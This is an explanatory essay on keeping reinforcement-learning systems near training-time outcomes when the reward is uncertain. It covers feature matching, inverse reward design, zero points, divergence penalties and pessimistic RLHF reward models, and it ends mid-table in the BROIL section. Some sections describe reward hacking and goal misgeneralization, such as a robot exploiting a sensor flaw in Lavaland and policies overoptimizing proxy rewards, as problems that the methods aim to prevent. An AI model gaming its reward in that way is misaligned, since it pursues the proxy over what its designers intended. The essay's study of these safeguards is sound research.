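# Staying close to training-time outcomes when the reward is uncertain

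## Why outcomes seen during design can serve as a safe baseline

In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies what a system should achieve through a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. An algorithm then searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. Whether the designer writes the function by hand or fits it to human judgments, the result is usually a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which would capture what the designer wants but which nobody has managed to write down. The proxy is good evidence about the true reward in the circumstances the designer had in mind, and much weaker evidence elsewhere. One cautious response is to treat the outcomes seen in the circumstances the designer had in mind as a baseline and keep the system near them. The argument for this rests on a short piece of mathematics, which also shows most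 of the argument's weaknesses.

### Many rewards, one behavior

Any given behavior is optimal under a large set of reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They were inferring rewards from behavior, but a designer who writes a reward and checks the resulting behavior faces the same ambiguity. As Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design*, a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it produce identical behavior in a test area without lava. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually imagine a distribution of behavior and pick a reward that captures the objective under that distribution. For example, a designer who rewards average speed as a proxy for good traffic flow is thinking of ordinary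 human driving.

Rewards that agree under the design conditions can disagree completely elsewhere. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a grid on which a robot slips. If it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so no behavior on the slippery grid can distinguish them. On a dry grid, where the robot always moves in the direction it steers, the first reward favors going right and the second penalizes it. Skalse and Abate prove that for the standard models of how people act on their rewards, any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, leaves candidate rewards as far apart as their measure allows. This is a worst case over all mathematically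 possible rewards, including very odd ones. They also sketch a less pessimistic analysis for cases where the true reward is likely to be simple.

Training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal even when that goal differs from the intended one in only a few training situations. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use a maze in which the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. If the cheese lies elsewhere in 1% of training mazes, and returns run from 0 to 1, a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may settle on that policy. Their remedy is to find the mazes that distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, and train on those. This requires a reward that is correct in those mazes, which they acknowledge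 may not be available in practice. Staying near a baseline is an option when the designer has no trustworthy reward for the unfamiliar situation.

### The vocabulary, with one robot

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and either a time limit or a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot carries parcels from a gate to a door. At the gate it can choose "path" or "lawn". "Path" takes it over four cells of gravel. "Lawn" takes it over two cells of grass with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the steering fails and it ends up on the gravel path.

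A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy that picks "path" and "lawn" equally often puts the robot on grass with probability 0.45 and on gravel with probability 0.55.

A reward is linear in features if it multiplies each of several measured quantities by a fixed weight and adds the results. Here the features are the numbers of gravel, grass and flower-bed cells a route crosses, and the designer's weights are −1, −3 and 0. The gravel route scores −4 and the grass route −6. The designer's own yard has no flower beds, so the flower-bed weight has no effect there, and the designer never thought about it.

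Feature expectations are the expected totals of the features under a policy. Always taking the path gives (4, 0, 0), and the half-and-half policy gives (2.2, 0.9, 0). Multiplying these by the weights gives the return, or expected total reward, which is −4 for the first policy and −4.9 for the second.

The occupancy measure describes where a policy spends its time. The half-and-half policy makes 3.1 cell visits on average, 2.2 of them on gravel, so its occupancy is 71% gravel and 29% grass. With discounting, earlier visits count more, and the usual definition scales the weights to sum to one. Two policies with the same discounted occupancy measure have the same feature expectations, but policies with the same feature expectations can have different occupancy measures.

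The robot now moves to a yard where a two-cell shortcut runs through a flower bed. The candidate weights for flower-bed cells are 0 and −10, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The average weight is −1, so a planner that maximizes expected return scores the shortcut at −2 and the path at −4, and the robot drives through the flowers. A worst-case planner ranks each option by its lowest return over the candidates. The shortcut then scores −20 and the path still scores −4, so the robot stays on the gravel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning because averaging over rewards is equivalent to planning with one average reward, which ignores the uncertainty.

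### The feature-matching guarantee

Write *w* for the weights, *μ* for the feature expectations of some policy and *b* for those of the baseline. The two returns differ by

*w*·*μ* − *w*·*b* = *w*₁(*μ*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*μ*₂ − *b*₂) + …

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and no weight is larger in size than the largest one. Therefore

|*w*·*μ* − *w*·*b*| ≤ (largest absolute weight) × (summed absolute change in feature expectations).

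If no weight exceeds 10 in absolute value and a policy raises the expected number of flower-bed cells by 0.1 while changing nothing else, its return differs from the baseline's by at most 1. If the policy matches the baseline exactly, the difference is zero for every *w*. Neither result requires knowing which candidate reward is the true one.

If the designer knows only that each weight lies between −10 and 10, no departure from the baseline is guaranteed to improve on it. For any departure, some reward in that range puts −10 on every feature that went up and +10 on every feature that went down, and under that reward the departure loses the full amount of the bound. The best achievable worst case relative to the baseline is therefore zero, and only matching the baseline's features exactly achieves it. A guaranteed improvement requires all the candidate rewards to agree that the change is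 better. In the robot's case, they all put −1 on gravel, so a three-cell gravel path beats the four-cell one by 1 under each. They don't all agree that crossing the flower bed is better.

The guarantee goes back to Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), which bounds the weights and measures the gap with slightly different norms, to the same effect. Abbeel and Ng wanted a machine to learn tasks such as highway driving from an expert, because even competent drivers cannot say how much a safe following distance matters relative to a preferred lane. Their algorithm estimates the expert's feature expectations from recorded trajectories. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is small. A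 suitable random mixture of the collected policies comes close to the expert's feature expectations, and so to the expert's return under the unknown reward, even though the weights found along the way may differ from the expert's.

How many demonstrations are enough depends on the number of features and the discount factor, and does not grow with the number of states. On a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, Abbeel and Ng's method approached the expert's performance with far fewer trajectories than a learner that copied the expert's actions and moved at random in states missing from the demonstrations.

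### What the guarantee leaves out

Suppose two gravel routes both cross four cells, and one of them runs over a garden hose. Their measured features are identical, but their true returns differ by the penalty for crushing the hose. Abbeel and Ng handle this by adding an error term to the reward. They show that the loss relative to the expert is at most proportional to the largest error in any state, which they describe as graceful degradation. But an error of size *e* at every step can add up to *e*/(1 − γ) for each of the two policies, so with γ = 0.99 the returns may differ by 200*e*. The bound is therefore reassuring only if the features miss minor details rather than hazards.

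Richer features help, but Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) note in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* that without privileged information, one cannot generally ensure that the features can express the expert's reward. They instead learn the features from data, and their method beats rival methods by 16% in average normalized return on simulated control tasks, given one demonstration per task. This is decent evidence that learned features capture ordinary performance on such tasks, but it has little bearing on whether they capture rare hazards.

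The other omission is the quality of the baseline. Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of simulated driving in each of five styles. In one, which they called "nasty", the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced this style well, with the collision feature averaging 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned policy. Matching guarantees a return equal to the baseline's, even when the baseline is terrible.

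### Three questions for any baseline

The baseline may come from an expert's demonstrations, the behavior the proxy produced in training, whatever policies happened to collect a dataset, or a system already in use. The reason for believing the outcomes were acceptable depends on the source, and for some datasets there is hardly any reason.

The derivation above compares two policies in the same environment, where at least one policy (the baseline's own) matches the baseline exactly. Totals carried over from another environment may be impossible to match. Suppose the robot brings its design-yard totals of (4, 0, 0) to a yard with two routes, one over six cells of gravel and the other over four cells of gravel and one of flower bed. The summed change is 2 for the all-gravel route and 1 for the flower route, so a robot that minimizes the change picks the flowers. A robot that chooses by the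 worst case over the earlier candidate weights picks the gravel, since the all-gravel route scores −6 and the flower route can score −14. When the baseline comes from another environment, the choice therefore depends a good deal on how heavily the method weighs each kind of departure.

Departure from the base policy, the trusted policy whose behavior supplies the baseline, can be measured in actions, visited states or features. Small differences in action can compound. A policy that departs from the base policy with probability 0.01 at each step has a 63% chance of departing at least once in 100 steps, and a single departure may lead to entirely new states. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a policy in a simulator of patients with diabetes that tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but it still drove glucose levels far outside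 the healthy range. Comparing visited states detects that drift. Comparing features detects it only if someone measured the right ones, but it leaves the system free to reach the same feature totals in a different way.

### Two ways to measure a departure

When the baseline is a probability distribution, over actions or over visited states, most methods use one of two divergences. Let *p* be the new policy's distribution and *q* the base policy's. The KL divergence is the average of log(*p*/*q*), and the chi-squared divergence is the average of *p*/*q* − 1, with both averages taken under *p*. Suppose there are two outcomes, one familiar and one rare, and the new policy produces each half the time. With natural logarithms:

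| Base policy's probability of the rare outcome | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 24.25 |
| 0.0001 | 3.91 | 2,499.25 |

Between the second row and the third, the rare outcome becomes a hundred times rarer under the base policy. The KL divergence slightly more than doubles, while the chi-squared divergence grows about a hundredfold. Because the KL penalty grows so slowly, a policy trained under it can still pursue outcomes that are very rare under the base policy if their proxy reward is high enough, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared.

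If the base policy never produces an outcome, both divergences are infinite for any policy that does. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive a chi-squared penalty from the worst case over all rewards correlated with the proxy. Similarly, they find that the correlation does not constrain rewards in states the base policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

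## Inverse reward design with training feature counts as the zero point

Inverse reward design treats the reward a designer has written as evidence about the reward the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed it for cases like that of Alice, an engineer who designs a robot for grass and dirt and never thinks about lava. The robot first infers a reward posterior, which is a probability distribution over possible true rewards, and then plans cautiously under it. Cautious planning also requires choosing which outcome counts as zero, which the inference does not determine. In their tests, the best choice was the feature counts that the written reward had produced in training, which makes the robot fall back on training-time outcomes when it is unsure.

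### From a written reward to a posterior

The inference assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy if it leads to good behavior, by the true reward, in the training environment. Two models make this precise. The first describes the robot as the designer imagines it. Given proxy weights, the robot follows each route with probability proportional to the exponential of the route's proxy return, so it usually picks routes that score well under the proxy and occasionally picks ones that score poorly. Averaging the features over those routes gives the proxy's training counts, *b*. The second model describes the designer, who writes a proxy with probability proportional to exp(β *w*·*b*) if the true weights are *w*. The number β represents the designer's skill. At β = 0 every proxy is equally likely, and at large β the designer almost always writes the best one available.

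Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(*w* | proxy) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·*b*) / *Z*(*w*)

Here P(*w*) is the prior, and the normalizer *Z*(*w*) sums exp(β *w*·*b*′) over the training counts *b*′ of every proxy the designer could have written.

A small example shows what the normalizer does. Suppose the training map has two routes, one over eight cells of dirt and two of grass, the other over four of dirt and six of grass. Alice could have written one of two proxies, each leading to a different route, and she wrote the one that leads to the first. Suppose also that the candidates for the true weights on dirt and grass are (−1, −2), (−1, −1) and (−2, −1). The first route returns −12, −10 and −18 under them. By these returns alone, the second candidate fits best, but only because its penalties are mild, since it is indifferent between the routes. Dividing by *Z* accounts for the −16, −10 and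 −14 that the other route would have earned. With β = 0.5 the likelihoods become 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12, so the candidate that favors the first route ranks highest and the one that favors the second ranks lowest.

If each candidate also has a weight for lava, that weight drops out, because neither route crosses lava and the weight multiplies zero in the numerator and in every term of *Z*. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the robot is as uncertain about lava after the inference as before, whatever lava weight Alice put in her proxy.

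In realistic problems *Z* is the obstacle. Every term requires solving a planning problem, to find out how the robot would behave under that proxy, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first samples a finite set of proxies, plans for each and adds up the results. They found that it helped to include the candidate *w* itself among the proxies. (The printed formula leaves the exponential off that term, which looks like a slip.)

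The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with an integral of exp(*w*·*μ*) over all routes in the training environment, where *μ* is a route's feature counts, and raises the result to the power β. This turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the proxy, then infers the reward as if it had watched an expert produce the feature counts of that behavior β times. β is larger when the robot assumes the designer is better at choosing proxies.

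The imagined demonstrations can produce more confidence than the exact formula. In the two-route case, the exact formula gives the indifferent candidate a likelihood of 0.5 at every β, because an indifferent designer would be equally happy with either proxy. But an indifferent demonstrator would be unlikely to take the same route β times in a row, so the approximation gives a likelihood of 0.5 to the power β, or 0.125 at β = 3. The extra confidence applies only to trade-offs that occur in training, and the lava weight drops out of both versions.

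### Why worst-case planning needs a zero point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same constant vector to the features of every training route leaves the posterior unchanged, since the added factor cancels between the numerator and *Z*. The posterior therefore carries information only about differences between routes, not about any absolute level. A planner that maximizes the average return is unaffected, because the shift changes every route's average return by the same amount. Worst-case planning is affected, because the shift changes a route's return by a different amount under each candidate reward, so a different candidate can become the worst one for that route.

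Suppose that in training the proxy produced counts of (8, 2, 0) for dirt, grass and lava. On a new map, the robot can take a lava route with counts (4, 0, 2) or a detour with counts (9, 2, 0). All candidate rewards give dirt a weight of −1 and grass a weight of −2, but the lava weight may be −10, 0 or +10.

Compared with the training counts, the lava route crosses four fewer cells of dirt and two fewer of grass, for a gain of 8, but it also crosses two more cells of lava. Its total gain is therefore −12, 8 or 28, depending on the lava weight. The detour crosses one more cell of dirt, so its gain is −1 under every candidate. The detour's worst case of −1 is better than the lava route's −12, so the robot takes the detour.

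If the lava route is the zero point instead, and the posterior, map and planning rule stay the same, the lava route scores 0. The detour has five more cells of dirt, two more of grass and two fewer of lava, which changes the reward by 11, −9 or −29. The worst case, −29, occurs when lava is valuable. The planner compares 0 with −29 and chooses the lava route.

In general, the robot picks the zero-point option unless another option scores higher under every candidate reward, so the choice of zero point sets the robot's default behavior. If nobody chooses it, the default depends on how the features happen to be encoded, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly undesirable.

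### The worst case as a distance penalty

Measuring from the training counts amounts to a penalty for moving away from them. Let ŵ be an estimate of the true weights, and suppose the true weights lie within distance *e* of it, so that *w* = ŵ + *d*, where *d* has length at most *e*. A route with feature counts *μ* then gains

*w*·(*μ* − *b*) = ŵ·(*μ* − *b*) + *d*·(*μ* − *b*)

over the training counts. The last term is smallest when *d* has its full length and points directly against *μ* − *b*. It then equals −*e* times the length of *μ* − *b*, so

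worst case = estimated gain − *e* × (distance from the training counts).

In the example, take ŵ = (−1, −2, 0). The lava route has an estimated gain of 8 and lies √24, or about 4.9, from the training counts. The detour has an estimated gain of −1 and lies at distance 1. With *e* = 1, the worst cases are 3.1 and −2, so the robot enters the lava. Once *e* exceeds about 2.3, it takes the detour. A designer who underestimates their own uncertainty and sets *e* too low therefore gets very little protection. Setting *e* too high is also a problem, because the estimated gain can never exceed the distance times the length of ŵ, here about 2.24. If *e* is larger than that length, every departure has a negative worst case and the robot matches training as closely as the map allows.

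A single radius *e* also treats all features as equally uncertain, but after inverse reward design they are not, because training reveals a good deal about grass and nothing about lava. If each weight has its own margin of error, the penalty becomes the sum of each margin times the change in that feature. With margins of 0, 0 and 10, the penalty applies only to changes in lava, the unfamiliar feature, so the lava route scores 8 − 20 = −12 and the detour −1, as in the worked example.

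Planners that subtract a multiple of the standard deviation behave similarly, because the standard deviation of *w*·(*μ* − *b*) also grows with the change in uncertain features. In a small example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with a posterior inferred from demonstrations, an agent could cut through a tile of unknown reward or go around it. Under the average reward, cutting through had a value of 8.0 and going around 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations reduced the value of cutting through to 2.7, and the agent went around.

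### Three candidates for the zero point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three zero points. The first is the initial state. If its features count as zero, waiting there scores zero under every candidate reward, and a robot whose estimates vary widely tends to stay where it is. This zero point is close to the inaction baseline in work on side effects.

The second is the training feature counts, as in the worked example. A route's baseline regret under a candidate reward is how far it scores below these counts. The planner picks the route whose largest baseline regret across the candidates is smallest.

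The third compares a route with the other available routes. It takes the route's score under each candidate and subtracts the logarithm of the maximum-entropy normalizer, a smoothed version of the best return that candidate allows. A route then does well if it compares favorably with the alternatives under every candidate. This is meant to correct for how much total reward the environment offers.

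These choices give the following worst cases for the two routes above. The second row assumes that the robot starts on dirt, and the fourth assumes that the two routes are the only options.

| Zero point | Lava route | Detour | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw counts) | −24 | −13 | Detour |
| Initial state | −18 | −2 | Detour, or staying put |
| Training counts | −12 | −1 | Detour |
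| Other available routes | −11 | −29 | Lava route |
| The lava route itself | 0 | −29 | Lava route |

The fourth row is surprising. Comparing a route with the alternatives penalizes missed opportunities as well as damage. If lava is worth +10, the detour falls 29 short of the best route, whereas the lava route falls only 11 short if lava is worth −10. A prior that lava is probably bad would not help by itself, because a worst-case planner ignores probabilities as long as +10 remains among the candidates. Raw counts happen to give the right answer here, but their zero point is a journey that crosses no cells, and there is no reason to consider that a sensible default.

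The planner must also either use the single worst candidate reward for the whole trajectory or pick the worst candidate separately at each step. Suppose one candidate gives −10 for lava and +10 for swamp, and another reverses the signs. A route that crosses one cell of each scores 0 under both candidates, so its whole-trajectory minimum is 0. The per-step minimum is −10 in each cell, for a total of −20. The per-step version is therefore more conservative, and it can reject routes that score acceptably under every candidate. It is also easier to compute, because the per-step minimum is an ordinary reward for each state, while the whole-trajectory version needs a method based on linear programming.

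### Lavaland

The experiments used Lavaland, a grid world where the robot moves in four directions over target, grass, dirt and lava cells. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recorded how often the robot touched lava, and compared inverse reward design, under both approximations, with a planner that optimized the proxy reward directly.

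In two simpler conditions, the robot had ready-made indicators for terrain. The first condition tested side effects. Lava had its own indicator, but training gave no evidence about that indicator's weight. The second tested reward hacking, where a robot exploits a flaw in its reward. Two sensors agreed on all terrain in training, but on the test maps one read lava as target and the other read it as grass. If the proxy relied on the sensor that read lava as target, a robot that simply maximized the proxy would go into the lava. Under inverse reward design, the true reward was just as likely to rely on the other sensor, so the worst-case planner headed for a target that both sensors recognized.

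Two harder conditions removed the indicators, and neither had a separate category for lava. Each terrain type generated noisy 50-dimensional observations, and the designer meant to give +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation condition, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier condition, the designer trained a classifier to sort cells into those three types and assigned the rewards to its outputs.

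Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in the simpler conditions and did about as well on raw observations. The second result is more impressive because the robot had not been told that a fourth kind of terrain existed. The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The classifier had to assign each lava cell to a familiar type, and there was a fair chance that it labeled at least one of them a target. This removed much of the evidence that lava was unusual before planning began. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the inference had to find a linear reward that fit the behavior on classified terrain and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. In practice, a system has to account for uncertainty about rewards before a classifier assigns new things to familiar categories.

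Before the main experiment, they ran a smaller comparison to choose the planning method, using the two simpler sets of features. Taking the minimum per step instead of per trajectory made the largest difference. They attribute this to the planner having only a finite sample of rewards from the posterior. With a per-step minimum, different sampled rewards can rate different unfamiliar terrains badly, whereas a whole-trajectory minimum needs one sampled reward that rates all of them badly. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains and each sampled reward has an independent 10% chance of rating any one of them badly. With 50 samples, the first condition holds about 98% of the time and the second about 5% of the time. So the advantage may come mostly from crude sampling, and could shrink with a better approximation of the posterior.

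The choice of zero point also made a substantial difference, and the training feature counts did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues believe this is because the training and test maps were very similar. Despite the new terrain, the robot could usually find a route resembling one from training. They expected the best zero point to depend on the situation and left that question to future work. The evidence for using training feature counts as the zero point is one preliminary comparison in a grid world where 95% of the test terrain was familiar.

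The measure of success also favors caution. It counts how often the robot touches lava but not how much useful work it gives up, so a robot that never moves would get a perfect score.

### What the method cannot do

A robot that plans for the worst case cannot tell whether something unfamiliar is dangerous or valuable. In the worked example, the robot avoids the lava route, even though that route would beat the training outcome by 28 if lava were valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with a giant pot of gold, which their robot would also avoid.

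The true reward, or something near it, must be among the candidates. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, a linear reward probably could not express what the designer wants from each type of terrain. The posterior would then spread over rewards that are all wrong, and even the lowest reward they give an outcome might be higher than its true reward. Feature matching has the same weakness.

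The designer model also makes a simple assumption, that designers make random errors and make fewer of them when the stakes are higher. It doesn't fit a designer who always forgets the same kind of hazard, or who misjudges how the robot will behave even in training. No human designers took part in the experiments. The inference also has to solve planning problems explicitly, which is easy on a small grid but takes a lot of computation almost anywhere else.

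### Asking the designer

A robot that can ask about lava doesn't have to avoid it forever. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the key to using the posterior well, and Mindermann, Shah and colleagues developed the idea in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). They note that a finished proxy reveals only what the designer considers best in the training environment, not how the designer ranks the alternatives.

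Their example is a flight-booking assistant. Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, and doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. The active version offers her a choice between two rewards that both ignore layovers. With one, the assistant would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither but prefers the second, so the system learns that she dislikes overnight flights.

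The system picks the question with the largest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. The subtraction gives a low score to questions that Alice would answer more or less at random. Depending on the question, Alice either chooses from a short list of complete rewards or adjusts one or a few weights while the rest stay fixed.

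Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flight choice and on navigation in a 10-by-10 grid, with 100 unseen test environments. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better generalization than ordinary inverse reward design, and actively chosen questions did substantially better than random ones. Questions about linear rewards were enough to infer a true reward that contained interactions between features. The answers were simulated from the designer model, with the same β used for inference. This made the test favorable, because real designers would depart from the model in ways the inference did not account for.

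The gain is limited for the lava problem. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot infer a feature's weight when the feature is absent from the training environment. However many questions Alice answers about a lava-free map, her answers reveal nothing about lava. Their planner also maximizes return under the average reward, so it isn't cautious while the weight of lava is unknown.

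The designer therefore has to consider other environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several environments, and the system combines them as independent evidence about one true reward. This reveals the lava weight if one of the environments contains lava, so someone must again have thought of lava. Here too, the planner uses the average reward.

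*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) collects environments from deployment. The agent acts on its current posterior over rewards, stores the environments it encounters, and at intervals asks the designer to compare rewards in each stored environment. Until it has the answers, it plans cautiously, scoring each state by either the worst sampled reward or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In simulation on a 12-by-12 grid, the batch version identified the true reward exactly after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. The single-environment version came close after about 50 answers but never identified it exactly. When Liampas introduced new features with each batch, the agent still reached optimal performance after about 40 answers. Early on, when the agent was very uncertain, the variance of its returns was roughly half that of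 a planner using the average reward.

This is probably the most practical of the three arrangements, since hazards the designer forgot appear during deployment, and the agent is cautious around them until someone labels them. But Liampas also reports "blindness to success", in which agents stayed near the start because every useful route was uncertain. With a large enough variance penalty, an agent might even prefer an action it knows is harmful to a helpful one whose reward is uncertain. The simulated designer again knew the true reward. Liampas did not compare zero points, although the penalty depends on the choice of zero point. The variance of a state's reward is zero when all its features are zero, so the planner treats states with features near zero as the safest, whatever zero means in that encoding.

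### Later evidence on the zero point

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison with a worst-case planner since 2017. The underlying problem has come up again in language model training, where developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. These choices determine only the difference between the two answers' scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that each reward model can therefore add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a given prompt. Taking the minimum over several models is meaningless until someone fixes those constants. The paper adds a training term that pushes the two scores in each compared pair to sum to zero. In effect, this puts the zero point at the typical answer in the training data, which is similar to using training feature counts.

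Theoretical work uses similar baselines. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts the return of a fixed reference distribution of trajectories. The subtraction does not change which policy is best under a known reward, but the analysis needs it because the uncertainty is about preferences between two trajectories, not the reward of one. Liu and colleagues' planner considers all rewards correlated with a proxy and gives each the same average under the base policy, which makes that policy the zero point. In Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, planning against an adversarially chosen reward reduces to ordinary preference training plus a loss for imitating a chosen baseline distribution. The imitation loss serves much the same purpose as the distance penalty derived above.

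In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea directly by adjusting a reward model so that it still explained people's choices but scored an optimized policy as low as possible relative to one that imitates the dataset. They then sampled several summaries per text and kept the one with the highest score. The chosen summaries beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, against 32.0% with the original reward model. This is good evidence for pessimism measured from the dataset's behavior, but they did not try another zero point, so it does not show that one would have done worse.

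Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the zero point in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They pass reward scores through an S-shaped curve that levels off at high values, with and without first subtracting the score of a reference answer. Win rates were consistently higher with the subtraction. They attribute this to learning speed rather than uncertainty. The policy starts out equal to the reference, so its scores begin where the curve is steepest.

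Which reference to subtract is less clear. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) recommends the 85th percentile of the base model's scores, which represents a good but achievable answer. Fu and colleagues tested a method of this kind, and its length-adjusted win rate against the starting model was 48% on one benchmark, compared with 71% for their own method. The two methods also use different curves, so the zero point may not explain the gap. *Poolwise* (2026) studied a different task, choosing the best answers from a pool covering many prompts, and found no clear improvement from subtracting a reference policy's average score.

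These results make it plausible that a familiar reference helps in training language models, but none of them involves a worst-case planner in a new environment, so they hardly bear on whether training feature counts are the right reference for such a planner. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object more generally to defining failure relative to one base policy, because falling below a good policy may do no harm and a single reference provides no scale for how bad a shortfall is. They propose judging performance against two values, the value if nobody deploys the agent and the much lower value of a simple trajectory unrelated to human preferences. The detour's worst case of −1 guarantees an outcome almost as good as the one in training, but that outcome may still be worse than leaving the robot switched off.

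## Demonstrated outcomes as a comparison point and as a boundary

Syed and Schapire (2007) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that Abbeel and Ng's feature matching keeps a learner's performance close to its demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator performs badly. There are two less restrictive ways to use a demonstrator's feature expectations. The learner can treat them as a comparison point and try to beat them under every plausible reward. Or the feature expectations of several demonstrators can form a boundary within which the learner is free to pursue a new goal.

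### Gaining on the demonstrator under every weighting

Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows the direction of each feature, so that more of it is never worse, but not how much each feature matters. The weights are therefore nonnegative and, after rescaling, sum to one. The learner picks a policy with feature expectations *μ*. An imaginary opponent then picks the weights that make this policy look worst next to the demonstrator, whose feature expectations are *b*:

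game value = max over policies of [min over weights of *w*·(*μ* − *b*)]

Suppose there are two features and the demonstrator is at (0.5, 0.5). A policy at (0.6, 0.7) gains 0.1 on the first feature and 0.2 on the second, so it gains at least 0.1 whatever the weights are. A policy at (0.9, 0.4) gains 0.4 if only the first feature matters but loses 0.1 if only the second does. With equal weights both policies gain 0.15, but the (0.6, 0.7) policy has the better worst case. The learner can raise the worst case to 0.15 by following the (0.9, 0.4) policy one time in six and the other policy the rest of the time, because this mixture gains 0.15 on each feature and therefore under every weighting.

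The game value is never negative. For any fixed weights, some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, and von Neumann's minmax theorem implies that a learner that can randomize loses nothing by moving first.

Every deterministic policy is a possible move, which makes too many to list, so Syed and Schapire's algorithm works in rounds. It starts with equal weights on the features and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight away from features on which that policy did better than the demonstrator and toward those on which it did worse, and repeats. It returns a random mixture of all the policies it computed. With enough demonstrations and rounds, the mixture's return is very likely to be at least the demonstrator's plus the game value, minus a small error. The number of rounds needed for *k* features grows with ln *k*, compared with *k* ln *k* in the guarantee for Abbeel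 and Ng's algorithm.

Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms in a driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, colliding 2.23 times per second. Feature matching reproduced that rate, while the game-playing learner drove at medium speed without any collisions. Another drove at top speed, was indifferent to collisions, and had 1.1 per second. Feature matching again reproduced the rate, and the game-playing learner cut it to 0.5.

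With no demonstrator, the algorithm again drove at medium speed without collisions. So the bad demonstrator did not help, and the fast one made the learner more dangerous than it would have been alone. Any policy slower than the fast demonstrator scores worse than it under the weighting that counts only speed, so the learner had to match its speed. A comparison point protects against doing worse than the demonstrator on any feature, including features on which the demonstrator did too much.

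The improvements depend on knowing the features' directions. When a feature's direction is unknown, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature again allows weights of either sign, as in the earlier case, so the game value is zero and the learner copies the demonstrator.

### Weighing rewards by their probability

The game also treats every weighting as equally relevant, even those that the demonstrations make very unlikely. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) instead uses a posterior over rewards. Its method, BROIL, can take this posterior from inverse reward design or infer it from demonstrations. In the second case, a reward is more probable if it makes the demonstrator's actions worth more than the alternative actions.

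BROIL measures risk by conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome over the worst 1 − α of the probability. With α = 0.95, this is the average over the worst 5%. The planner maximizes

λ × (average outcome) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk)

where λ = 1 ignores risk and λ = 0 considers only the bad tail. The outcome can be the policy's return, which gives the absolute objective. Or it can be the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward. Brown and colleagues call this version the baseline regret objective, although positive numbers are good.

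The two objectives can disagree about which route is risky. Suppose a demonstrator takes a path over four cells of gravel, and the robot could instead take a shortcut over one cell of gravel and two of flowers. Four candidate rewards are equally likely:

| Gravel weight | Flower weight | Return of path | Return of shortcut | Shortcut minus path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −4 | −1 | 3 |
| −1 | −6 | −4 | −13 | −9 |
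| −5 | 0 | −20 | −5 | 15 |
| −5 | −6 | −20 | −17 | 3 |

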